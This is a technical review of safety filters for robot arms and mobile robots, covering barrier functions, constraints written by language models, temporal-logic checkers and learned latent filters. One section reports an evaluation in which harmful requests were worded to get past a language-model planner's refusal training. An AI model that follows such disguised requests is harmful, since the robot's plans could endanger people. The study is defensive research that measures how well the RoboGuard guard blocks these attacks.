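A badly tilted plane understates the gap. Two balls with a radius of 5 centimetres and centres 20 centimetres apart have a gap of 10 centimetres. If n points along the line between the centres, h is also 10 centimetres. With a tilt of 30 degrees h falls to 7.3 centimetres, and with 60 degrees it is zero, as if the balls were touching. Funada and colleagues prove that the largest value of h over all tilts equals the true distance, and they rotate the plane towards that tilt as the robot moves. Any plane with h above zero is enough to prove that the ellipsoids are apart, so a better tilt only gives the robot more freedom.

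AEGIS puts an ellipsoid with half-lengths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres around the gripper. Its quadratic program has one linear constraint and takes 0.356 milliseconds per step on a system with a desktop graphics card, less than 2% of the control cycle. That time excludes the five perception steps, which run once, before the robot moves. If someone moves an obstacle after that, its keep-out region stays in the old position.

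### Finding the target from the policy's attention

*Your Model Already Knows* introduces a filter called KNOWS, which treats every movable object it detects as an obstacle except the one the policy is reaching for. The filter identifies that object from the policy's internal computations, so it needs no separate vision-language model.

VLA models such as π0.5 are transformers, networks in which *attention weights* set how much each part of the input contributes to each part of the output. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The UCLA researchers recorded the weights of every head in π0.5 over four episodes and looked for the heads that put the most weight on the object the robot had to pick up or, later, on the object's destination. They used the highest-scoring head, number 3 in layer 12, in all their main experiments.

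At each control step, KNOWS adds up the weight on each object over the last few camera frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that a large or nearby object doesn't rank first just because it takes up more of the image. If the top object leads by a set margin, KNOWS exempts it from the keep-out regions. Otherwise it exempts nothing, which is cautious but also keeps the robot away from its target.

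Reading the weights takes only 0.8 milliseconds, because the policy has already computed most of what is needed. KNOWS also runs a second neural network to outline the objects in every image, which takes 19.3 milliseconds. The depth calculation takes 9.1 milliseconds, matching the weights to objects 9.4, and the quadratic program 11.4. The reported total of 49.3 milliseconds barely fits into a 50-millisecond control step. That total excludes the policy, which ran on a separate graphics card and takes 243 milliseconds for each chunk of eight actions, or about 30 milliseconds per step. If the policy and the filter had to take turns on one processor, each step would take about 80 milliseconds.

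KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to each object at the start and then updates only its centre, so a bottle that falls over keeps its upright ellipsoid. When the arm hides an object from the camera, KNOWS leaves the ellipsoid at its last position.

A more serious weakness is that the attention weights reflect which object the policy is heading toward, which may not be the one specified in the instruction. If the policy mistakes a glass for the bowl, most of the weight may well fall on the glass, and KNOWS would then remove the glass's protection. The researchers recorded attention in 80 episodes without using it for control. When they compared every successful episode with every failed one, early attention was focused more strongly on the correct target in the successful episode in 89% of the pairs. The signal therefore tends to be weaker when the policy is about to fail.

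The researchers call their h a "practical safety margin" rather than a formal certificate because they merged two conditions for separation into one. This is more cautious than necessary, since a plane fits between the ellipsoids whenever h(n) is at least zero. The quadratic program leaves a larger gap in the guarantee because it uses a linear approximation of h around the current state, so the true h can be lower than predicted after the robot moves.

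### One function for the whole scene

Ellipsoid filters need a separate constraint for each object. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) instead derives a single h from an *occupancy map*, a grid of small cells marked as free or occupied. The distance to the nearest occupied cell is a flawed choice for h, though an obvious one, because its gradient jumps wherever two obstacles are equally near. Across a corridor 1 metre wide, for example, this distance rises to 0.5 metres at the centre line, where its slope abruptly reverses.

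The Caltech method obtains a smooth h by solving *Poisson's equation*:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f in free space, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The designer chooses f, which must be negative everywhere. In the corridor, with f = −2, the solution is h = x·(1 − x), where x is the distance from one wall. The function h is zero at both walls, positive between them and smooth at the centre line.

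The same equation gives the steady temperature in a room where heat enters the air evenly and every surface stays at zero degrees. The left-hand side measures the difference between h at a point and its average nearby. Because f is negative, h is above that average, so it can't have a minimum in free space. The minimum must be on the obstacle surfaces, where h is zero, so h is positive throughout free space. Hopf's lemma shows that h also rises from every surface with a nonzero slope, as Nagumo's condition requires. The obstacles can have almost any shape, although the proof assumes that sharp corners have been smoothed.

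The gain has a slightly different effect here because h is not a distance. At 10 centimetres from the corridor wall, h is 0.09 and its slope is 0.8. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach at 0.225 metres a second, compared with 0.2 if h were the distance. Doubling f would double both h and its slope, so the speed limit would stay the same.

A computer solves the equation by repeatedly replacing the value in each free cell with the average of its six neighbours plus a small amount that depends on f. Starting from the previous solution saves time. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, solving the equation this way took an average of 2 milliseconds for a million cells on a graphics card.

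### Covering the arm and its load

VLPSA, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, evaluates h at sample points on the arm. Every point on the arm's surface has to be within a distance ε of a sample point, and the software pads the obstacles by the same ε. This is enough to keep the whole arm clear, because if every sample point is at least ε from every real obstacle, the spheres of radius ε around the sample points lie in free space, and together they cover the arm.

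Wider spacing between sample points means fewer constraints but more padding. In the earlier Caltech study, a spacing (ε) of 10 centimetres gave 30 sample points, and 5 centimetres gave 121. To pass through a gap, the arm needs its own thickness plus ε on each side, so a link 10 centimetres thick needs a gap of 30 centimetres when ε is 10 centimetres. When ε was 20 centimetres or more, the padding left so little room that the quadratic program sometimes had no solution. The later system, VLPSA, uses a spacing of 2 centimetres, which would let the same link through a gap of 14 centimetres.

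When the gripper closes on an object, VLPSA adds sample points on the surface of a box around it. These points move with the gripper and enter the same quadratic program as the other sample points. The proof requires the object to stay inside the box, so on the physical arm the researchers enlarge the box by the furthest distance they expect the object to shift in the gripper, then cut away any part with no sensor readings within that distance. The software also ignores sensor readings close to the added points, as it does near the arm itself.

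The robot must be able to touch the target object and the place where it will put that object. A detector draws boxes around both, and the software clears everything inside the boxes from the occupancy map. Any other object inside a box also loses its protection.

*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* excludes the arm's base and the links nearest it from what the filter can guarantee when an obstacle approaches. The base can't move, and those links have too few joints below them to move out of the way.

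### Joining a coarse and a fine grid

Small cells let the arm work close to clutter, but the number of cells grows with the cube of the resolution. Wilkinson and colleagues timed several grids for a workspace 2.4 metres on each side:

| Cell size | Number of cells | Poisson's equation | Quadratic program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.5 million | 3.4 ms | 0.7 ms | 6.5 ms |
| 2 cm | 1.7 million | 9.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 23.1 ms |
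| 1 cm | 13.8 million | 91.8 ms | 0.6 ms | 261.6 ms |
| 3 cm, with 1 cm in the task area | 0.6 million | 4.8 ms | 1.4 ms | 8.5 ms |

The totals include other processing. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 26 centimetres in the time the uniform 1-centimetre grid needs, but less than 1 centimetre in 8.5 milliseconds. Every grid got the same 100 rounds of averaging, but larger grids usually need more rounds to settle, so the uniform 1-centimetre grid would probably take even longer to reach the same accuracy.

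The combined version solves Poisson's equation twice, on a coarse grid for the whole workspace and on a fine grid for a cube half a metre wide around the task. The software marks a coarse cell as occupied if any fine cell inside it is occupied. Space that is free on the coarse grid is therefore free on the fine grid too, and a point is safe if either grid shows it as safe. This amounts to using the larger of the two values:

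h = max(h_coarse, h_fine)

Taking the maximum also removes false walls around the task. The solver sets h_fine to zero on the outer faces of the small cube, even in empty air, so the fine grid alone would put a wall at each face. Where a face lies in open space, h_coarse is positive, so the maximum is positive too.

The maximum has a kink where the grid with the higher h changes. To avoid a sudden change in the command, the software applies one inequality per grid at each sample point and loosens the one with the lower h in proportion to the difference in h. The timing test had 679 sample points and so 1,358 inequalities, but solving them was still much faster than solving Poisson's equation.

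### Following a moving hazard

Agarwal's filter, developed at Purdue University, uses the same separating planes as AEGIS and nearly the same perception steps, with Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model. It protects more of the arm, with one ellipsoid for the gripper, one for the wrist and three overlapping ones along the forearm. Each ellipsoid adds a plane and an inequality to the same quadratic program, which takes about 2 milliseconds to solve on a laptop CPU.

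Finding the hazard takes much longer. On the laptop's integrated graphics processor, the vision-language model needs 1,146 milliseconds and the detector another 458. The software therefore runs them only at the start and then follows the hazard by *optical flow*, which estimates how patches of an image move from one frame to another:

1. At the start, the tracker selects a grid of pixels around the hazard's centre and keeps those whose depth matches the centre's.
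2. Every fifth control step, it finds where these pixels have moved. It drops any that don't return to their starting place when it tracks them backwards, or whose depth no longer fits.
3. It shifts the centre in the image by the median movement of the remaining pixels.
4. It extends a ray from the camera through the shifted centre to the horizontal plane at the hazard's original height, and moves the ellipsoid by the resulting displacement.

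An update takes 3.1 milliseconds. If the displacement is implausibly large or the image patch no longer resembles the hazard, the tracker leaves the ellipsoid in place and searches nearby.

The fourth step works for a glass that slides across a table but not for one that someone picks up. If the camera looks down at 45 degrees and the glass rises by 10 centimetres, the ray meets the plane 10 centimetres behind the glass, so the ellipsoid ends up 10 centimetres too far back and 10 centimetres too low. The tracker also keeps the ellipsoid's original shape and orientation, so a glass that tips over can extend outside it.

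Agarwal also repeated the detection at fixed intervals, but this prevented no more collisions than leaving the ellipsoid in place. To avoid jumping to a different object, the software rejected any new position more than 5 centimetres from the last accepted one, which also excluded many correct detections. It accepted an update in only 184 of 624 episodes.

With optical flow, the hazard's estimated position was off by about 5 centimetres. The error was still 3.7 centimetres when the simulator supplied the hazard's true motion, so the original fit caused much of the error. Tracking more often did not reduce the error. Errors of this size weaken the filter but do not disable it. In scenes with a stationary hazard, when Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid by 2.5 centimetres, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions. With a shift of 5 centimetres, it kept 73%. The spare volume inside the ellipsoids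 probably absorbs some of the error.

Misidentifying the hazard is harder to compensate for. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect description, so the filter guarded the wrong object.

### What each filter leaves unguarded

| Filter | Guarded parts of the robot | Obstacles | Position updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper | One named object | None after the start |
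| KNOWS | Gripper | Every object it outlines, except the target | 20 a second |
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | Everything its sensors detect, except in the target boxes | 40 a second |
| Agarwal's filter | Gripper, wrist and forearm | One named object | 4 a second |

On a table with two glasses, AEGIS and Agarwal's filter protect at most one of them. KNOWS protects both from the gripper, but the forearm could still knock either over. VLPSA protects both from the entire arm if its sensors can detect them, but it needs much more equipment. Its physical set-up used two lidar scanners and two stereo cameras, whereas Agarwal's fitted and tracked the hazard with one depth camera.

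Only VLPSA extends protection to whatever the robot is holding. The gripper's ellipsoid in AEGIS reaches at most 12 centimetres from its centre, so most of a 30-centimetre ladle held by its end would be outside the ellipsoid. Adding sample points or another ellipsoid would be straightforward in principle, but the software would first have to measure the ladle.

The filters also handle an obstacle's speed differently. VLPSA's barrier condition includes the rate at which h changes at a fixed point as obstacles move. Agarwal's filter updates the hazard's position but treats it as stationary between updates, so the permitted approach speed doesn't account for a hazard moving towards the arm.

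None of the four filters limits how hard the gripper hits the object it is supposed to pick up, because each exempts that object from its constraints. They also guard only against contact, so none enforces semantic constraints such as keeping a full cup away from a laptop.

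## Tests of constraints written by language models

Semantic constraints depend on what the objects are. For example, a robot may carry a dry sponge over an open laptop, but not a full cup of water. Similarly, the filter in *CSF* (2026) lets a robot throw a punch towards an object but redirects the punch to a safe motion if a person is present.

Engineers can't list every dangerous pairing of objects in advance, but language models can often recognise one when given the objects' names. Several research groups therefore have a language model write the constraint and a classical controller enforce it. The model runs only occasionally, for instance once per scene or instruction, and must answer in a format the controller can use. The controller's proof covers only the constraint as written, which may not match the real hazard.

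### From a list of hazards to barrier functions

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues describe a filter of this kind for a seven-jointed Franka arm. It works as follows:

1. From 50 to 200 colour and depth images, the software builds a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels each object.
2. For each object, it asks GPT-4o which positions of the held item would be unsafe, out of 12 relations such as "above", "under" and "around". It also asks whether the arm should be cautious near the object and whether the held item may rotate.
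3. It turns each unsafe relation into a region that the gripper may not enter. For "above", it copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets, which gives a column over the laptop.
4. A quadratic program keeps the gripper out of these regions. The same program prevents collisions and enforces the joint limits.

In the simplest case the region is an ellipsoid. For a gripper level with its centre, the barrier function is

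h = (r/R)² − 1

where r is the gripper's distance from the centre and R is the ellipsoid's half-width in that direction. If GPT-4o advises caution, the filter makes the function α smaller. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 with caution. If R is 20 centimetres and the gripper is 30 centimetres from the centre, it may approach at 10 centimetres a second normally, or at 2.6 with caution. Neither setting limits motion along the edge of the region, so the arm could still carry the cup past the laptop quickly.

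The protection against tilting is weaker. The program penalises rotation but doesn't forbid it, because a strict limit would more often leave the program without a solution. The median rotation speed was 75% lower when the constraint was active, but there is no proven limit on how far the cup can tip.

In the main test, people steered a physical arm by remote control. The researchers recorded 40 trajectories per method, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object, and counted the share of time steps in which the arm broke any constraint. Five of the combinations show the pattern:

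| Held object and scene | No filter | Geometric filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, near books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, near books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, near a laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle, near balloons and a paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife, near balloons and a paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the arm obeyed GPT-4o's constraints. The researchers scored the arm against the same list that the filter enforced, so this test didn't check whether the constraints were right.

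A separate test compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 constraints that the researchers had defined as correct. When one prompt asked for all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of those it listed were correct. Asking about one object and one relation at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At the higher rates, a set of scenes that needs 50 constraints would also get about 33 unnecessary ones. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on validation data, so accuracy could be lower in unfamiliar scenes.

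Brunke and colleagues then applied the filter to learned policies in a real kitchen. It prevented unsafe actions such as putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a user study, the filter didn't slow people moving bottles by remote control, who completed 132 transports an hour with it and 120 without it. Without the filter, they broke constraints 5% of the time.

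### Instructions given while the robot is running

People may also want to give a robot their own rules, such as staying quiet around a patient's bed. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a filter for wheeled robots that accepts such rules. GPT-4o converts each rule into five fields: the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning rate. Other software finds the object in the camera images and marks it on a floor map.

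A predictive filter then simulates 50 possible command sequences, refines the search, and scores each sequence by its smallest safety margin. For "be extra careful near stairs", the margin is

l = max(d, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω))

Here d is the robot's distance from the stairs minus the distance it must keep, v is its speed, and ω is its turning rate. The minimum is positive only if the robot's speed and turning rate are both low enough. The maximum is positive if the minimum is positive or the robot is far enough away. The robot can therefore pass close to the stairs only if it moves and turns slowly.

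The researchers tested the system in 12 simulated indoor and outdoor scenes, with five runs for each instruction and a limit of 35 seconds per run:

| Type of rule | Runs | Obeyed, geometric filter only | Obeyed, language filter | Timed out, language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object or area | 20 | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 80% | 100% | 8% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
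| Move slowly near something | 30 | 17% | 93% | 3% |
| Several rules at once | 15 | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The robot broke a rule in only three of the 110 runs with the language filter but ran out of time in 14. In some of those 14, the software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In others, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a route existed.

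These results don't isolate the filter's contribution, because the path planner also received the forbidden areas and could steer around them. The simulator supplied exact positions and noise-free images. The method doesn't formally guarantee lasting safety, because it checks only a short time ahead and its random search can miss a safe sequence.

GPT-4o tried five times to turn each of 12 instructions into a constraint. It wrote a correct constraint in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, which is safer than guessing. However, 12 instructions are a small sample of what people might say to a robot.

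The researchers also put the system on a TurtleBot 2 in a cluttered office and told it not to go under a standing desk. With only a geometric filter, the robot tried to take a shortcut under the desk, but with the language filter it went around it.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules concern what happens over time, which a region on a map can't express. *Linear temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The rule that a robot must close the fridge if it has ever opened it becomes

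G(open → F closed)

G means "at every point in the plan", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F means "now or at some later point". Software turns the formula into an *automaton*, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. This one needs only two states. Opening the fridge moves the plan into a state where the robot still has to close it, and closing it moves the plan back. A plan that ends with the fridge open breaks the rule, but the formula sets no time limit, so the robot could leave the fridge open for hours before closing it.

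*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tests plans written by GPT-4 against safety rules. A person states each rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into logic, and an expert checks the formula. An automaton built from the formula then checks every step that the planner proposes. If a step would break a rule, the software rejects it and prompts the planner for another, giving the reason.

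In one example, a robot in the kitchen had to reach the toilet. It had to visit the bedroom, living room and bathroom in that order. GPT-4 first proposed the bathroom and then the living room. After two rejections with explanations, it began with the bedroom.

The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. They ran one set of tests with rules about rooms and another with rules about objects. When the rules were only in the planner's prompt, the planner followed them in 56% of runs in both sets. With the automaton and expert-checked formulas, it followed them in every run and completed 98% of tasks.

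Spot, a four-legged robot, also performed two tasks with up to ten rules each. It obeyed all the rules in every run with the automaton, compared with 34% of runs when the rules were only in the prompt. With more than five rules in the prompt, it never obeyed them all.

The perfect scores were nearly guaranteed, because the researchers used the same automaton to reject steps and to define a violation. In the Spot tests, they also assumed no translation errors or mechanical failures. The weak results for rules in a prompt are more informative, although newer models may follow long lists of rules better than GPT-4 did.

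### A separate model as a guard

Researchers have induced robots driven by language models to accept harmful instructions by wording the instructions to get past refusal training. A guard that reads the same wording might fail in the same way. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which is designed for this threat and therefore uses a separate model that never receives the user's request.

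The robot's designer gives this model a few general rules. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. The model also receives a map of named places and objects and a description of what the robot can do. It goes through the rules one at a time and writes temporal-logic constraints for the current situation. For example, if the map contains a person, the model may write that the robot must never go to that person.

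A second component translates the planner's proposal into the same logic and tests it against the constraints. A plan that passes runs unchanged. The researchers say the component repairs a plan that fails, keeping as much as possible of what the user wanted, but their published algorithm returns either the original plan or the safety specification alone.

In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues tried 70 harmful requests in three environments. They obtained the following rates of unsafe plans:

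| How the request was worded | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| To get past the planner's refusal training | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| To get past RoboGuard as well, with access to its internal state and the map | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner's refusal training stopped nearly all the plain harmful requests but few of the disguised ones. RoboGuard blocked most of the disguised requests and still allowed all ten harmless tasks in the test.

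On a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot, disguised requests produced unsafe plans in every case without RoboGuard and in none of 35 cases with it. The 35 cases were five wordings each of seven requests, so they provide less evidence than 35 independent cases would. Even if they were independent, the true rate of unsafe plans with RoboGuard could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

RoboGuard can only write constraints about things on its map. In one trial, the map contained no people at first, so the robot was free to explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the plan to approach that person. Its constraints refer to destinations, so a motion filter has to control how closely the robot passes a person on the way to somewhere else.

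*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system that combines both levels. One language model plans, and another reviews the plan for hazards such as two robots working in the same space. Software converts the reviewer's constraints into barrier functions. For example, "Robot 1 must not collide with table A" becomes a keep-out region with the table's measured position and size.

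The tests of the planning part covered 40 simulated tasks for teams of one to three robots. Another language model judged each plan against 15 risk criteria. With GPT-4o as the planner, the reviewer cut the average number of violations per task by 47%, from about 35 to 18. With DeepSeek-r1 as the planner, the average was about 8. The reported 77.5% reduction is relative to GPT-4o without a reviewer, so part of it may come from DeepSeek-r1 being a better planner.

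The violation counts also depend on a language model's judgement. They cover only written plans, so they don't test the barrier functions, which the researchers demonstrated in one task with two Kuka arms on mobile bases. When a person approached, one arm moved back, and the robots then finished the task. Motion-capture cameras tracked the objects, and the person wore a tracking helmet, so the robots didn't have to recognise anything from ordinary images.

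### When the constraint is wrong

A controller that enforces constraints perfectly will also enforce a wrong one. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot can keep its arm well clear of the pitcher, obey every constraint and still pull the pitcher onto the floor.

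Two of the studies measured how much the wording of the constraints matters, by changing how the constraints were written while enforcing them in the same way:

| System and test | How the constraints were written | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip, rules about rooms | GPT-4, unchecked | 16% |
| Safety Chip, rules about rooms | GPT-4, checked by an expert | 0% |
| Safety Chip, rules about objects | GPT-4, unchecked | 6% |
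| Safety Chip, rules about objects | GPT-4, checked by an expert | 0% |
| RoboGuard, disguised requests | GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 4.3% |
| RoboGuard, disguised requests | GPT-4o without it | 12.8% |
| RoboGuard, disguised requests | GPT-4o without it, with more random output | 25.7% |

In one example without step-by-step reasoning, RoboGuard's model left out the constraint about a person and banned the robot from a doorway that the robot only needed to keep clear.

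Trials on a physical robot show the same weakness. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, in which a vision-language model infers rules from camera images as the robot moves and barrier functions enforce them. CORE's probabilistic guarantee allows for errors in perception. Tsai and colleagues report that the failures that remained in 30 trials with a four-legged robot came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

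Unnecessary constraints can stop the robot from doing its job. The Safety Chip completed 76% of tasks with unchecked formulas for rules about rooms, and 98% after the expert corrected them. Counting only violations would not reveal this difference. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a better test, in which the robot approaches both a forbidden object and a harmless one under the same constraint, and a good filter stops only the approach to the forbidden object.

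One remedy is to have people approve the constraints. The expert's checks removed every violation in the Safety Chip tests, which is good evidence that people can catch translation errors. But the expert has to know temporal logic, although the five-field forms in Feng and colleagues' system are easier for an ordinary user to read. There may also be far too many constraints to check. In a scene with 17 objects, which Brunke and colleagues also tried, 12 relations per object make 204 possible constraints for each held item. Approval can't reveal a hazard that nobody has written down, such as the caught cord.

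Who gives the approval also matters. Tsai and colleagues argue that a guest may ask a robot to fetch something but shouldn't be able to lift the homeowner's ban on entering a room. They point out that current VLA models generally have no such hierarchy of authority. RoboGuard avoids the problem by taking its general rules only from the designer, but this makes it less flexible.

A separate checking model works well against manipulation, as RoboGuard's results show, but less well against ordinary mistakes. RoboGuard's planner and guard both used GPT-4o and the same map, so they could make the same mistake. Brunke and colleagues ask GPT-4o each question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but repeating the question doesn't help if the model consistently misjudges a particular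 object.

A fixed geometric layer has the clearest benefit because it doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. In Brunke and colleagues' filter, GPT-4o can add forbidden regions and slow the arm down, but it can't remove the constraints against collisions. Too many wrong regions could still leave the shared quadratic program without a solution. A designer should therefore let the program relax the language model's constraints first and the collision constraints last.

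However, the geometric filter gives little protection against the hazards that the language model was supposed to identify. With only this filter, the arm carrying water near books broke constraints in 65% of time steps. The filter can even cause such a hazard by braking hard. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, which tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

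The three remedies work best together because each covers errors that the others miss, but none would reliably detect the caught cord. Tsai and colleagues propose that when a robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask the user before moving the lamp. They suggest testing this by changing only the cord's route between trials and measuring whether the pitcher moves.

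## Tests of safety filters learned from images

If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out, even if the arm avoids every obstacle. No simple formula describes how a soft bag and its loose contents move, so an engineer can't write a barrier function for the spill. Tearing and toppling pose the same problem. But people can easily recognise these failures in a photograph, and *latent safety filters* are built on the labels people give such images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method, which applies reachability analysis to a learned representation of camera images.

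### From camera images to a safety value

The researchers build the filter as follows:

1. They record images and commands from many robot movements, including random motions, successes and failures.
2. They train a *world model* on the recordings. Its encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and a command.
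3. They label each recorded image as failed or not failed, and train a classifier that gives latent states a positive score ℓ if they are safe and a negative one if they have failed.
4. They solve the reachability problem by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot spills nothing during this stage. This produces a value function V and a fallback policy that keeps V as high as it can.
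5. When the robot is in use, the world model predicts the result of the nominal action. If V would fall below a small threshold, the fallback policy's command replaces the nominal action.

The classifier alone would act too late, because it detects a spill only when sweets are on the table. V should turn negative as soon as no command can prevent the spill. In a simulated test where a robot knocked over two blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier registered a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

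Even the latent state for a simple simulated car has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. Reinforcement learning instead approximates the solution to a discounted equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

Here z is the latent state, a the command, z′ the predicted next state and γ a discount factor just below 1. If the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the method averages V over them, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes the worst outcome.

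Discounting makes training converge but can cause the filter to miss distant failures. Suppose a failure is unavoidable in n steps, and ℓ is 1 until then and −1 afterwards. The equation gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, V is positive whenever the failure is at least seven steps away, so the filter would treat the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. With γ at 0.995, this happens only when the failure is at least 139 steps away.

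### Results with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. They started the car in 250 states from which a perfect controller could avoid a collision. The fallback policy learned from images avoided a collision from 240 of them, and one learned from exact positions did so from 246. Approximating the value function therefore accounted for about four of the image-based policy's ten failures, and working from images accounted for the rest.

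In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, a method that estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when the risk exceeds a limit. They ran each version 50 times:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
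| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter cut failures from 18 to 10, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. The comparison with SQRL is clearer, because halving SQRL's risk limit stopped the robot from finishing most of its runs, while the latent filter left none unfinished.

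The researchers then trained a filter for a physical Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. They used 1,300 recorded trajectories, of which 1,000 were random motions and 150 were deliberate spills. To get a reliably bad policy, they trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed.

That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, not counting runs in which the gripper missed the bag. In three of those four spills, only one sweet fell out. In the fourth, the bag lost 24% of its contents. The filter also did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single sweet both with and without it.

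The same filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth, although its training had included only red bags on a wooden table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and differ in weight. The researchers suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had learned only how one kind of bag moves.

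### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A world model can make a plausible prediction even for a situation its training data never covered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a forbidden area missing from the data, and the model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions is too optimistic where the data are scarcest.

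Their filter, UNISafe, adds a group of smaller networks that also predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little. But some outcomes are random however much data there is, so each network also estimates the spread of its prediction, and the filter compares their disagreement with this spread. For two networks predicting a single number, with equal spreads σ and predictions Δ apart, the uncertainty score is

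u = −ln[ (1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²))) / 2 ]

If two predictions of a block's position differ by 2 centimetres and σ is 5 centimetres, u is 0.02 and the disagreement is unremarkable. If σ is 0.5 centimetres, u is 0.67 and the same disagreement is a sign of missing knowledge.

The filter then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ, κ·(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scale factor. A prediction with u above the threshold ε therefore counts as a failure, just like a spill, and reinforcement learning looks for commands that avoid both.

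The researchers set ε with *conformal prediction*, which derives a threshold from recordings kept out of training. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level of u that only a small, chosen share of its steps exceed. With 99 such trajectories and a tolerance of 10%, ε is the 90th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of having its own level at or below ε. This limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many dangerous, unfamiliar situations it misses.

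The value function's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a simulated car test whose training data contained no failures, the function correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When the researchers raised ε by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

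| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with random variation counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter, but it intervened five times as often, and most of the failures it prevented became unfinished runs. The last row shows the benefit of separating missing knowledge from randomness. Without that separation, the robot failed slightly less often but ran out of time in more than a quarter of its runs.

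The researchers also trained UNISafe for a physical arm playing Jenga, using 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. A replayed sequence can't adapt to the filter's corrections, so this test measured whether the tower stayed up but not whether a policy could still finish its turn.

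UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. A prediction that UNISafe treats as familiar can also be wrong, because its networks learn from the same recordings and may all make the same mistake.

### Why yes-or-no labels can stall the robot

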